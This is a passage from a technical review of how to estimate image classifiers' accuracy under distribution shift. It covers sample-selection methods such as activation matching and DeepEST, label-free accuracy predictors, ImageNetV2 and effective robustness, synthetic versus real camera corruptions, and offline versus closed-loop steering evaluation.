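3. Draw 300 random groups of five further images.
4. Add the group that brings the sample's shares closest to the pool's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sample reaches the planned size.
6. Label the sample and take the share of correct predictions as the estimate.

They measure closeness by the average cross-entropy over the m neurons,

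−(1/m) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>z</sub> P<sub>pool,i</sub>(z) · log P<sub>sample,i</sub>(z)

where P<sub>pool,i</sub>(z) is the share of pool images for which neuron i falls in section z. The value is lowest when the sample has the same shares as the pool. Choosing 100 images took about 8 seconds for LeNet-5 on a laptop and 7 minutes for VGG-19 on a server, which is negligible compared with the cost of a biopsy.

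The table gives the variance ratios in the 16 main experiments. Each ratio is an average over sample sizes from 35 to 180, with 50 repetitions at each size.

| Data | No simulated fault | Simulated fault |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.588–0.708 | 0.380–0.499 (swapped labels) |
| Driving frames | 0.588–0.592 | 0.426–0.526 (patches), 0.375–0.481 (lighting) |
| ImageNet | 0.471–0.567 | 0.436–0.470 (low resolution) |

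Unlike sampling by confidence, this method did better than random sampling in every experiment, and its advantage was larger when there was a fault. For ResNet-50 at low resolution, the ratio of 0.436 means that the standard error with 180 labels falls from about 3.5 points to 2.3. Random sampling would need about 410 labels to reach 2.3.

Four further experiments used pools of only 100 or 300 images, and the average ratios were between 0.375 and 0.594. Part of this gain may come from the baseline, which Li and colleagues describe as independent random draws that can pick the same image twice. Drawing 30 of 100 images without repetition multiplies the variance by (100 − 30) / (100 − 1), or 0.71, even without any matching. For 50 of 300 images, the factor is 0.84.

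### Whether the estimate is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Li and colleagues state that their estimator is unbiased, citing the identity E[H] = E[E[H|Z]]. It would be if the sample reproduced the pool's full distribution of Z and the choice among images with the same Z were random. But the algorithm matches each neuron's distribution separately and only approximately. It also makes some images more likely to enter the sample than others, and the unweighted share of correct answers does not correct for that.

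Bias matters because an estimator's mean squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias, and more labels reduce the variance but not necessarily the bias. Guerriero and colleagues published results that can be used to check the activation method for bias. They ran it 30 times on each of five networks, with 200 labels each time, and reported the average number of errors in the sample. The table shows this average converted to an accuracy in percent.

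| Network and data | True accuracy | Average estimate | Difference | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.1 | 98.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.7 | 99.0 | +0.3 | 0.1 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7 | 83.1 | +2.5 | 0.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 72.1 | +1.6 | 0.6 |

For ConvNet12, the average estimate is too high by more than six standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The variance was only 37% of that of random sampling, as good as the best results in the original experiments. But the bias offset nearly all of this reduction, so the mean squared error was only about 5% lower than with random sampling.

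Li and colleagues compared each estimate with the true accuracy, so any bias already counts against their method and does not invalidate the ratios they measured. But someone who uses the method once, in the field, gets no reliable confidence interval, even though the estimate may be closer to the truth. The usual formula for the standard error assumes a random sample, and there is no simple replacement for a sample that an algorithm has optimised.

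### Looking for errors while estimating accuracy

If the network is accurate, a sample that mirrors the pool contains few errors, so most of the labelling confirms correct predictions. Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST to find many errors and still estimate accuracy. It selects the first image at random. With a probability of 0.8, each later selection favours images for which the network's confidence is low or its activations are far from those for the training images. Otherwise, the selection is random.

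Such a sample contains too many errors, so DeepEST weights each error by the inverse of the image's chance of selection. If an image was ten times as likely to be selected as under random sampling, an error on it counts as a tenth of an error. The weighting removes the bias but can make the estimate unstable. If the network misclassifies an image with high confidence, that image may enter the sample only through the fifth of choices made at random, and the mistake then counts as about five errors. With 200 labels, one such mistake lowers the estimated accuracy by 2.5 points.

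The next table compares two versions of DeepEST to random sampling, all with 200 labels. One version uses confidence alone, and the other combines it with the distance from the training data. Relative precision is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method, so a value above 1 means the method has a lower error than random sampling.

| Network and data | Errors found: random | Errors found: confidence | Errors found: combined | Relative precision: confidence | Relative precision: combined | Relative precision: activation matching |
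|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.86 | 0.89 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.81 | 2.48 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.81 | 1.05 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The version that uses confidence alone finds the most errors but always estimates accuracy less precisely than random sampling. The combined version estimates accuracy very precisely on MNIST, but less precisely than random sampling for both VGG-16 networks. A tester can use either version to find errors for retraining, but neither can be relied on to estimate accuracy better than random sampling on a new dataset.

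The last column is also a first independent check of activation matching. The geometric mean of its values is about 1.1, whereas a method that needs half as many labels would score 2. With only 30 repetitions, chance could move each value by about a third.

### Re-evaluations from 2024 to 2026

Random sampling has mostly done well in later comparisons. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two steering networks for the Udacity frames. Stratified random sampling ranked among the best three for estimation most often, in 22 of 24 comparisons. Plain random sampling did so in 12. Most differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

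Activation matching ranks first for mean error on steering in the paper's own ranking, although the text says it never reached the top three. On CIFAR-100, it did not improve steadily with more labels. For one of three networks, it was less accurate with 800 labels than with 50, as one might expect of a biased estimator.

When Guerriero and colleagues tested stratified sampling, they split each classification dataset at random into training images and a pool, so there was no shift between the two. They also took more labels from groups in which a score such as confidence varied more. Their good result therefore doesn't show whether the method would still work under the label swaps that made sampling by confidence fail in 2019.

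Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did include shifts in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They tested 15 ways of choosing which images, texts or Android apps to label, using 50 to 200 labels. In the shifted settings, half of the pool was original data and half was shifted, for example by the corruptions in MNIST-C. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true scores, in percentage points.

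| Method | Classification, 22 settings | Steering, 8 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1.97 | 1.60 |
| Activation matching | 3.3 | 10.03 |
| DeepEST | 22.68 | 1.95 |

Random sampling had the lowest average error of all 15 methods in classification. The result for DeepEST is misleading, however, because Zhang and colleagues apparently used the raw share of correct answers without the weights that DeepEST's designers intended. On the original MNIST digits, LeNet-1 misclassified 30% of the images that DeepEST selected, compared with about 5% of the whole pool. This difference of 25 points almost equals the reported error of 25.57 points.

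That explanation doesn't apply to activation matching, which uses no weights. Its poor results on the Udacity frames contradict a 2019 study in which it beat random sampling on the same dataset. The two studies used different steering networks and scores, and may also have used different programs. Until someone resolves the contradiction, a tester who needs a dependable estimate has little reason to prefer activation matching.

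*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated such comparisons with 17 language models that classify program code. Scores based on uncertainty were good at finding errors early, while scores based on internal activations were more reliable for estimating accuracy. This partly supports the original argument for using activations, but the results varied considerably between tasks and models.

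### Predicting accuracy without labels

Several methods claim to need no labels from the field at all. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten of them on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Four did best overall:

- *Average thresholded confidence (ATC)* uses labelled images from the original setting to find a confidence threshold that a share of images equal to the accuracy exceeds. The share of field images above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy.
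- *Agreement* measures how often different networks give the same answer, since this share often falls along with accuracy.
- *Neighbourhood invariance* measures how often slightly altered copies of an image get the same answer.
- *COTT* measures how far the predictions on field images are from the mix of true classes in the original data, and applies a threshold to these distances.

Yu and colleagues scored each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies on a dataset. A value of 1 means the method ranks the models correctly, 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the true one, and −1 means its ranking is the reverse of the true one.

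| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | Corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | Blond men, rare in training | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
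| CheXpert | X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

The accuracy predictions are good on synthetic corruptions, which earlier studies of these methods mostly used, but much less reliable on many other shifts. On CheXpert, a hospital that picked the network with the best COTT score would tend to get one of the worst-performing networks.

Confident errors are again a likely cause. Most blond people in the CelebA training photographs are women, so networks learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond. COTT has the additional problem of assuming that the mix of classes hardly changes. The methods did not fail in this way when Yu and colleagues predicted accuracy separately for each class of another dataset that lacked such a misleading association.

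Even a correlation of 0.99 would not show the owner of a single network how accurate it is, because a method that overestimated every network's accuracy by 20 points would still rank them perfectly. None of the ten methods ranks the networks by clean accuracy, the obvious alternative, so the correlations don't show how much the unlabelled field images add to what a buyer already knows.

### Correcting the prediction with a few labels

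A company doesn't have to choose between predictions and labels. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends the difference estimator, which combines them. If c<sub>i</sub> is the network's confidence on image i, and h<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated accuracy is

(average of c<sub>i</sub> over the pool) + (average of h<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub> over the labelled sample)

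The first term predicts accuracy without using labels, and the second corrects that prediction. If the network is overconfident by 15 points on average, the second term is about −15 points. With a random sample, the estimate is unbiased even if the confidence values are badly wrong. The tester can calculate the estimate's standard error from the spread of h<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>.

Bad confidence values still make the estimate somewhat less precise. In the earlier example, with accuracies of 95% and 45% in the two halves of the pool, confidence values that matched these accuracies would reduce the variance by 30%. If the network had the same confidence values but was right on 70% of each half, the variance would be 30% higher than with plain random sampling, which is much less than the threefold increase from sampling by confidence.

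Accuracy predicted without labels can also be used to decide when labelling is needed. In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) monitored a digit classifier over eight rounds and labelled images only when the predicted accuracy fell too far. From the fourth round, they swapped the labels 2 and 7 in the incoming data, which lowered the true accuracy from 86% to 70%. A monitor that relied on the training data and the network's activations still predicted 87%, so it never triggered labelling.

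A second monitor also used rules about which digits could appear on each of three input forms. It predicted 68% accuracy and raised the alarm, and DeepEST then estimated 71% from 500 labels. After two further rounds of labelling and retraining, accuracy rose to 89%. The monitor caught the exchange of 2 and 7 because those digits belonged to different forms. It would probably have missed an exchange of 1 and 7, which shared a form. Labelling 100 random images in every round would have guarded against both exchanges, since a fall in accuracy from 86% to 70% is about 3.5 times the standard error of such a sample.

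## Comparing synthetic drops with drops on new photographs

Software changes one known property of an image and leaves the scene unchanged. New photographs differ from the old ones in many ways, such as viewpoint, background and the kind of object shown, and nobody can list them all. Accuracy on blurred or darkened images helps predict accuracy on new photographs only if networks that do well on the altered images also tend to do well on the new photographs.

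### A second ImageNet test set

The mildest natural shift is a new test set collected in the same way as the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built such a set, ImageNetV2. Researchers had been tuning their networks on the same ImageNet validation images for almost ten years, so the published accuracies might have become too high. The new images came from four steps:

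1. Search Flickr as the makers of ImageNet had done, keeping to photographs uploaded in a similar period.
2. Show paid crowd workers grids of 48 images and ask them to select those that contain a given object. At least ten workers saw each image, and every grid included some original validation images.
3. Calculate each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it.
4. For each of the 1,000 classes, choose ten new images whose selection frequencies match those of the original images, and remove wrong labels by hand.

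Most networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the 10,000 new images. Sampling error explains only about one point of this.

| Model | Original validation images | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (a method older than deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
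| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point that later networks gained on the old validation images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. If years of tuning had fitted the networks to the old images, the gains on the new images would have been smaller than those on the old. The result is good evidence against the most worrying kind of overfitting, though Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have caused a drop of about the same number of points in all the networks.

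They suspected that the new images were slightly harder, and tested this by drawing two more sets from the same pool of candidates.

| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. The matched set had a slightly higher selection frequency than the original validation images (0.73 against 0.71), so its images should have been about as easy, but accuracy on them was lower.

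### Noise in the selection of images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attribute most of the drop to the small number of workers who judged each image. They compare the matching step to sorting coins. Suppose one pile contains only two-headed coins and another contains 10,000 fair ones. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that match the two-headed ones by landing heads every time. About ten fair coins will pass, but they will land heads only about half the time in the next ten flips.

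Candidate images from Flickr are like the fair coins because they match their labels less well on average than ImageNet's images, which had already passed a selection. If eight of ten workers select a Flickr image, it is often a weaker image that happened to be shown to generous workers. An ImageNet image with the same count is more likely to be one that would get a higher count from other workers.

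A simplified model shows how the number of workers n affects the result. If the true selection frequencies s follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β on Flickr, and one with parameters α + 1 and β in ImageNet, the matched set has the distribution

p<sub>new</sub>(s) = n/(n + α + β) · p<sub>ImageNet</sub>(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p<sub>Flickr</sub>(s)

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set is no better than unselected Flickr images. With 40 workers, this share falls to 9%.

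Engstrom and colleagues then had about 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new set, which had appeared to lead by two points, was 4.5 points behind. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because of stricter worker screening. The researchers also found the effect in the original data, where matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the drop in accuracy from 12 points to 14.

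To estimate how much of the drop this explains, they reweighted the ImageNetV2 images to match the original set's mix of selection frequencies. The estimate depends on how they allowed for the noise that remains even with 40 workers.

| Treatment of selection frequency | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| As published in 2019 | 11.7 points |
| Reweighted with the new measurements | 5.7 points |
| Also corrected by the jackknife, a general method for reducing bias | 4.6 points |
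| Also corrected by a statistical model of the noise | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The slope of the line also falls, from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Newer networks may therefore have no extra advantage on the new images, but they still show no sign of overfitting. The remaining 3.6 points could come from a real difference between the photographs, from overfitting, or from further bias, which is possible because the correction does not account for some workers selecting images more freely than others.

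Most of the 11.7-point drop comes from how strictly the makers of the test set selected the images, rather than from the images being new, though the networks do misclassify them. Selection can affect a company's results in the same way if it photographs its own products and keeps only the pictures its labellers approve. To check for this, the company can mix old and new test images after the selection and have different labellers judge both.

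### Effective robustness

On ImageNetV2, more accurate networks tend to lose slightly less, so a small drop may reflect only high clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with effective robustness, the accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy that the trend across ordinary networks predicts:

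ρ = A<sub>shift</sub> − β(A<sub>clean</sub>)

Here β is the trend fitted to networks that had no special training for robustness. The next table applies the straight line from 2019 to two hypothetical networks.

| | Network F | Network G |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy on ImageNetV2 | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy drop | 10.0 points | 12.0 points |
| Prediction of the trend | 1.11 × 72 − 20.2 = 59.7% | 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% |
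| Effective robustness | +2.3 points | −0.6 points |

G is still the better choice for a buyer because its shifted accuracy is higher. For researchers, F's positive value suggests that something in its design or training helps with new photographs beyond its effect on clean accuracy, and that the same technique might improve G.

A model's effective robustness depends on the shape assumed for the trend, especially if the model is weak. The straight line predicts 18.8% for the Fisher vectors, which scored 24.1%, so their effective robustness appears to be 5.3 points. Recht and colleagues found that a line fits better after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy A by Φ<sup>−1</sup>(A), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A probit line through AlexNet and ResNet-152 predicts 25.1% for the Fisher vectors, which makes their effective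 robustness −1.0 points.

Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model that would produce such a line. Each image has a difficulty τ and each network a skill s, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

A = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Changing the test set changes only μ and σ, which are the same for every network, so the transformed accuracies on two test sets lie on a straight line. Recht and colleagues stress that the model is only an illustration, but it shows when accuracies may not follow the line. It assumes that the same images are difficult for every network, which may not be true of a network trained in a different way.

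A network can also have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted data than an ordinary network. Taori and colleagues tested groups of nearly identical video frames and counted a network as correct only if it classified the worst frame in each group correctly. On one such set, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but compared with ordinary versions of ResNet-50, adversarial training lowered accuracy on these worst frames by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues call the change in shifted accuracy that a technique causes its relative robustness, and a useful technique has to improve both relative and effective robustness.

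### 204 networks under 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, including 38 types of corruption and seven natural shifts. The trend explained almost all the variation among ordinary networks on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

Among the networks with special training, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new photographs better than the average across corruptions did, but networks trained on brightness changes or blur gained little on those photographs.

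The correlation is low partly because none of the more accurate networks lies more than about two points above the ImageNetV2 trend, which leaves little effective robustness for any corruption test to predict. Even so, the result weakens the case that the large gains on ImageNet-C carry over to ordinary photographs.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. A network trained with 300 million additional images had 1.1, because its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 the trend predicted. Another network trained on the same 300 million images was slightly below the trend. Training on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left the networks on the trend, so the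 number of images alone doesn't seem to affect effective robustness. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels might.

Augmentation also helped on ImageNet-R, one of the more extreme natural shifts, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it. Synthetic alterations therefore prepare a network for some natural shifts but not others.

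Taori and colleagues regard drops on ImageNetV2 as failures of the networks because, in an experiment they cite, people were about equally accurate on the old and new images. But Engstrom and colleagues' workers selected the new images less often. Both results can be true if some of the new images are easy to miss in a grid of 48 but recognisable to someone who looks carefully.

ImageNet-A shows more clearly how a test set's construction can determine its results. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The rise is this steep because ResNet-50 was used to select the photographs.

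### A more balanced selection of corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, suspected that the choice of corruptions was part of the problem. They started with 40 corruptions and measured, for every pair, how much training on one protects a network against the other. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of protection, which gave six groups. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained damage and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture.

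For each combination, they then drew 1,000 random test sets with equal numbers of corruptions from each chosen group. For 21 networks, they correlated the average accuracy drop on each synthetic set with the drop on five natural test sets. The table shows the average correlations.

| Natural test set | 3 corruptions from each of 2 groups | 1 from each of 6 groups | 3 from each of 6 groups | ImageNet-C |
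|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| ObjectNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The variety of corruptions matters more than their number for predicting drops on new photographs. Six corruptions from six groups predict these drops slightly better on average than the 15 in ImageNet-C. Balance between the groups also helps. When Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions in balanced sets of twelve so that some groups dominated, the average correlation fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.68.

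But the improvement over ImageNet-C is modest and comes from the renditions, drawings and filtered images. ImageNet-C is still the better predictor for ImageNetV2, the set closest to ordinary photographs, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

Its correlation of 0.86 there is much higher than the 0.24 reported a year earlier, but the two studies used different networks and correlated different quantities. Laugros and colleagues used plain accuracy drops, while Taori and colleagues removed the part that clean accuracy predicts. Laugros and colleagues consider their networks' clean accuracies comparable, but the networks range from a ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101, so differences in general quality could still account for much of the agreement. The higher figure is useful for getting a rough idea of which networks will lose the most accuracy on new photographs, but it doesn't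 show that making a given network more robust to corruptions will help it there.

### Whether the trend still holds

Researchers still use ImageNetV2. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes it as a test of natural changes in how people sample and collect images. *WISE-ATTA* treats results on corruptions and natural shifts as complementary.

The linear ImageNetV2 trend from 2019 has remained accurate for networks trained on ImageNet. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested twelve networks that had learned their features from ImageNet photographs without labels, a method that was rare in 2019. The trend predicts the ImageNetV2 accuracy of all twelve to within two percentage points, although every network scored slightly lower than predicted.

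The order changes on renditions and sketches. DINO, the most accurate of the twelve on the original validation images, came seventh on renditions and eighth on sketches. MoCo, third on the original images, came first on both. The two differ in accuracy by only 0.7 points on the original images and 0.3 on ImageNetV2, but by 6.9 on sketches. Clean accuracy therefore predicts accuracy on similar photographs well, but it is a poor way to choose between closely matched networks for a different kind of picture.

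Larger networks usually lose less accuracy under a shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which varies the strength of a shift continuously, attributes this to their higher accuracy on unaltered images rather than to their number of parameters.

The trend can also be nonlinear or negative. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes nonlinear relations between a model's accuracies on different parts of the data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), by Teney, Oh and colleagues, reports cases in which models with higher clean accuracy did worse on the shifted data. In those cases, anyone who selects models by clean accuracy will discard the ones that do best under the shift before testing them on it.

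A tester with several networks but no labels from the field can partly check whether accuracy on the new data follows a linear trend with accuracy on the old. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the share of images on which pairs of networks agree follows a line from the old data to the new if and only if accuracy does. If the plot of agreement is scattered, that is a reason not to extrapolate from clean accuracy.

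Two studies from 2025 make a stronger case for synthetic corruptions. Both test semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, on ACDC, a set of real road scenes in conditions such as fog, snow and darkness. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* reports a very strong correlation between networks' average scores on synthetically corrupted images and their scores on ACDC, and concludes that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions.

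That conclusion goes too far, because the studies correlate raw scores, and a generally better network will score higher on both sets. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports a strong correlation for artificial snow but only weak ones for fog and brightness. These correlations are with ACDC as a whole, so testing whether artificial fog can stand in for real fog would require a comparison with the foggy scenes alone.

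Effective robustness is harder to interpret for models trained on web-scale data. For a network trained on ImageNet, the validation images resemble the training data, and the new photographs are the shifted data. For a model trained on billions of captioned web images, the validation images may be no closer to the training data than the new photographs are. If such a model lies above the trend, it may be unusually good on the new photographs or just less specialised in the old ones. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) also finds that models trained on web-scale data do well on controlled datasets but are often less effective on real-world ones.

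### Real cameras under controlled light

A test can also change the light and the camera while keeping the pictures the same. For ImageNet-ES, described in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) showed ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off. The test set has 1,000 original pictures from 200 classes. For each lighting condition, the camera took five shots with automatic exposure and 27 with fixed combinations of light sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. Every photograph has a known label and an unaltered original, as in ImageNet-C, but the noise, blur and loss of contrast come from a real lens and sensor.

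A screen emits its own light, so the lamps have a limited effect on photographs of it. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore photographed printed pictures under six lighting conditions, producing a dataset of 192,000 images called ImageNet-ES Diverse. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes the prints as a more realistic test of ambient light than the screen. The table gives accuracy in percent for both tests.

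| Network | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, average of fixed settings | Prints, automatic | Prints, average of fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 62.0 | 66.3 | 33.6 | 21.4 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

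The first three networks were trained on ImageNet, OpenCLIP-h on two billion captioned web images, and DINOv2-g on 142 million selected images. OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g do much better than the other three on every camera test. These two are almost equal in accuracy on the original pictures but 17.3 points apart on automatically exposed prints. EfficientNet-B3 also beats SwinV2-B on all four camera tests despite lower clean accuracy, so the close relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy on ImageNetV2 does not extend to these photographs.

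The averages over fixed settings are hard to interpret because the settings cover a wider range than anyone would use in one room, and some of the pictures no longer show anything recognisable. Between the darkest and the brightest setting, the shutter stays open 250 times as long, the ISO value rises 64-fold and the aperture admits about ten times as much light, which together change the recorded brightness by a factor of about 160,000. Automatic exposure is closer to normal use, but a bright screen in a dark room is an unusual scene for a light meter. This may be why automatic exposure often does worse than the average fixed setting with the screen but better with the prints.

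With the best fixed settings, ResNet-50 classified 80.1% of the screen photographs correctly in the 2024 study. Its accuracy on the same pictures therefore falls by about 6 points or about 54, depending on the exposure. Switching the lamps on or off had a smaller effect. It changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points for the four networks compared under automatic exposure, and by as much as 18.2 points under one fixed setting.

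The 2024 study also directly tested whether training on software-altered images helps a model with images from a real camera. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and tested each version on matching classes from all three sets.

| Fine-tuning images | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, with only cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
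| The same with software augmentation, including AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half of the originals replaced by camera photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Camera photographs and software augmentation | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Each kind of training helped mainly with its own kind of test. Software augmentation raised accuracy on software corruptions by 6.4 points but did not improve accuracy on the camera photographs. Training on camera photographs raised accuracy on those by 6.2 points and on ImageNet-C by only 0.8. The training photographs came from the same studio as the test photographs, so the 6.2-point gain is weak evidence that this training would help with another camera.

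The experiment used only 1,000 original pictures for fine-tuning, so full training with augmentation might transfer better. A fully trained ResNet-50 with the same two augmentation methods scored 61.4% on the fixed settings, compared with 50.2% for the standard version. But it was also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two changes helped.

If poor exposure causes the loss, changing the camera settings may be a better remedy than retraining. The method in the 2025 study takes several pictures of each scene and keeps the one on which the network is most confident. With all 27 settings, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 32.1% to 78.6% on the screen and from 17.6% to 43.3% on the prints. Using all 27 takes 2.4 seconds per scene, which is too slow for a moving car, but a version limited to fast shutter speeds needs only 0.16 seconds. The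 method would fail where the network makes a confident mistake on a badly exposed picture.

An engineer can run a smaller version of this test with the product's own camera by printing 1,000 labelled test images and photographing them in the lighting where the product will work. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The result includes the effects of the real lens, sensor and image processing. But flat prints have no depth, the objects in them cast no new shadows, and those objects all come from the old test set. The engineer therefore also needs some new photographs from the place of use.

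## Comparing offline steering error with driving behaviour

The results for patches, changed lighting and 1 − MSE came from offline testing, which runs a network on recorded images. A human drove the car in those recordings, so the network's errors had no effect on where it went. In closed-loop testing, the network steers a real or simulated car, so each error changes the next image it receives. A network can do well in one kind of test and badly in the other.

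### How small steering errors add up

Suppose a network turns the front wheels too far to the left by a constant angle δ on a straight road and never corrects itself. After t seconds at speed v, a car with L metres between its axles has left its line by about

y = v² · t² · tan δ / (2L)

The table shows the result for an error of 1 degree at 30 km/h, with 2.8 metres between the axles.

| Time | Direction of travel | Distance from the line |
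|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3° off | 0.22 m |
| 2 seconds | 6° off | 0.87 m |
| 3 seconds | 9° off | 1.95 m |

Suppose another network's error alternates each frame between 1 degree left and 1 degree right. At 20 frames per second, its car is only about 3 centimetres off the line after three seconds. The two networks have the same MSE because squaring removes the sign.

When a steering error makes the car drift, the camera's view changes, and most networks adjust their steering in response. A good network steers back toward the middle of the lane. A recording of a human driver can't show whether a network will do this, because the driver stayed near the middle and the camera recorded the road only from there.

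Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, compared three steering networks in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025). One network learned only from recordings of human driving. The other two learned in simulators built from real recordings, where they had to recover from their own errors. All three then drove in a different simulator, starting slightly out of position.

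| Training | Offline error | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
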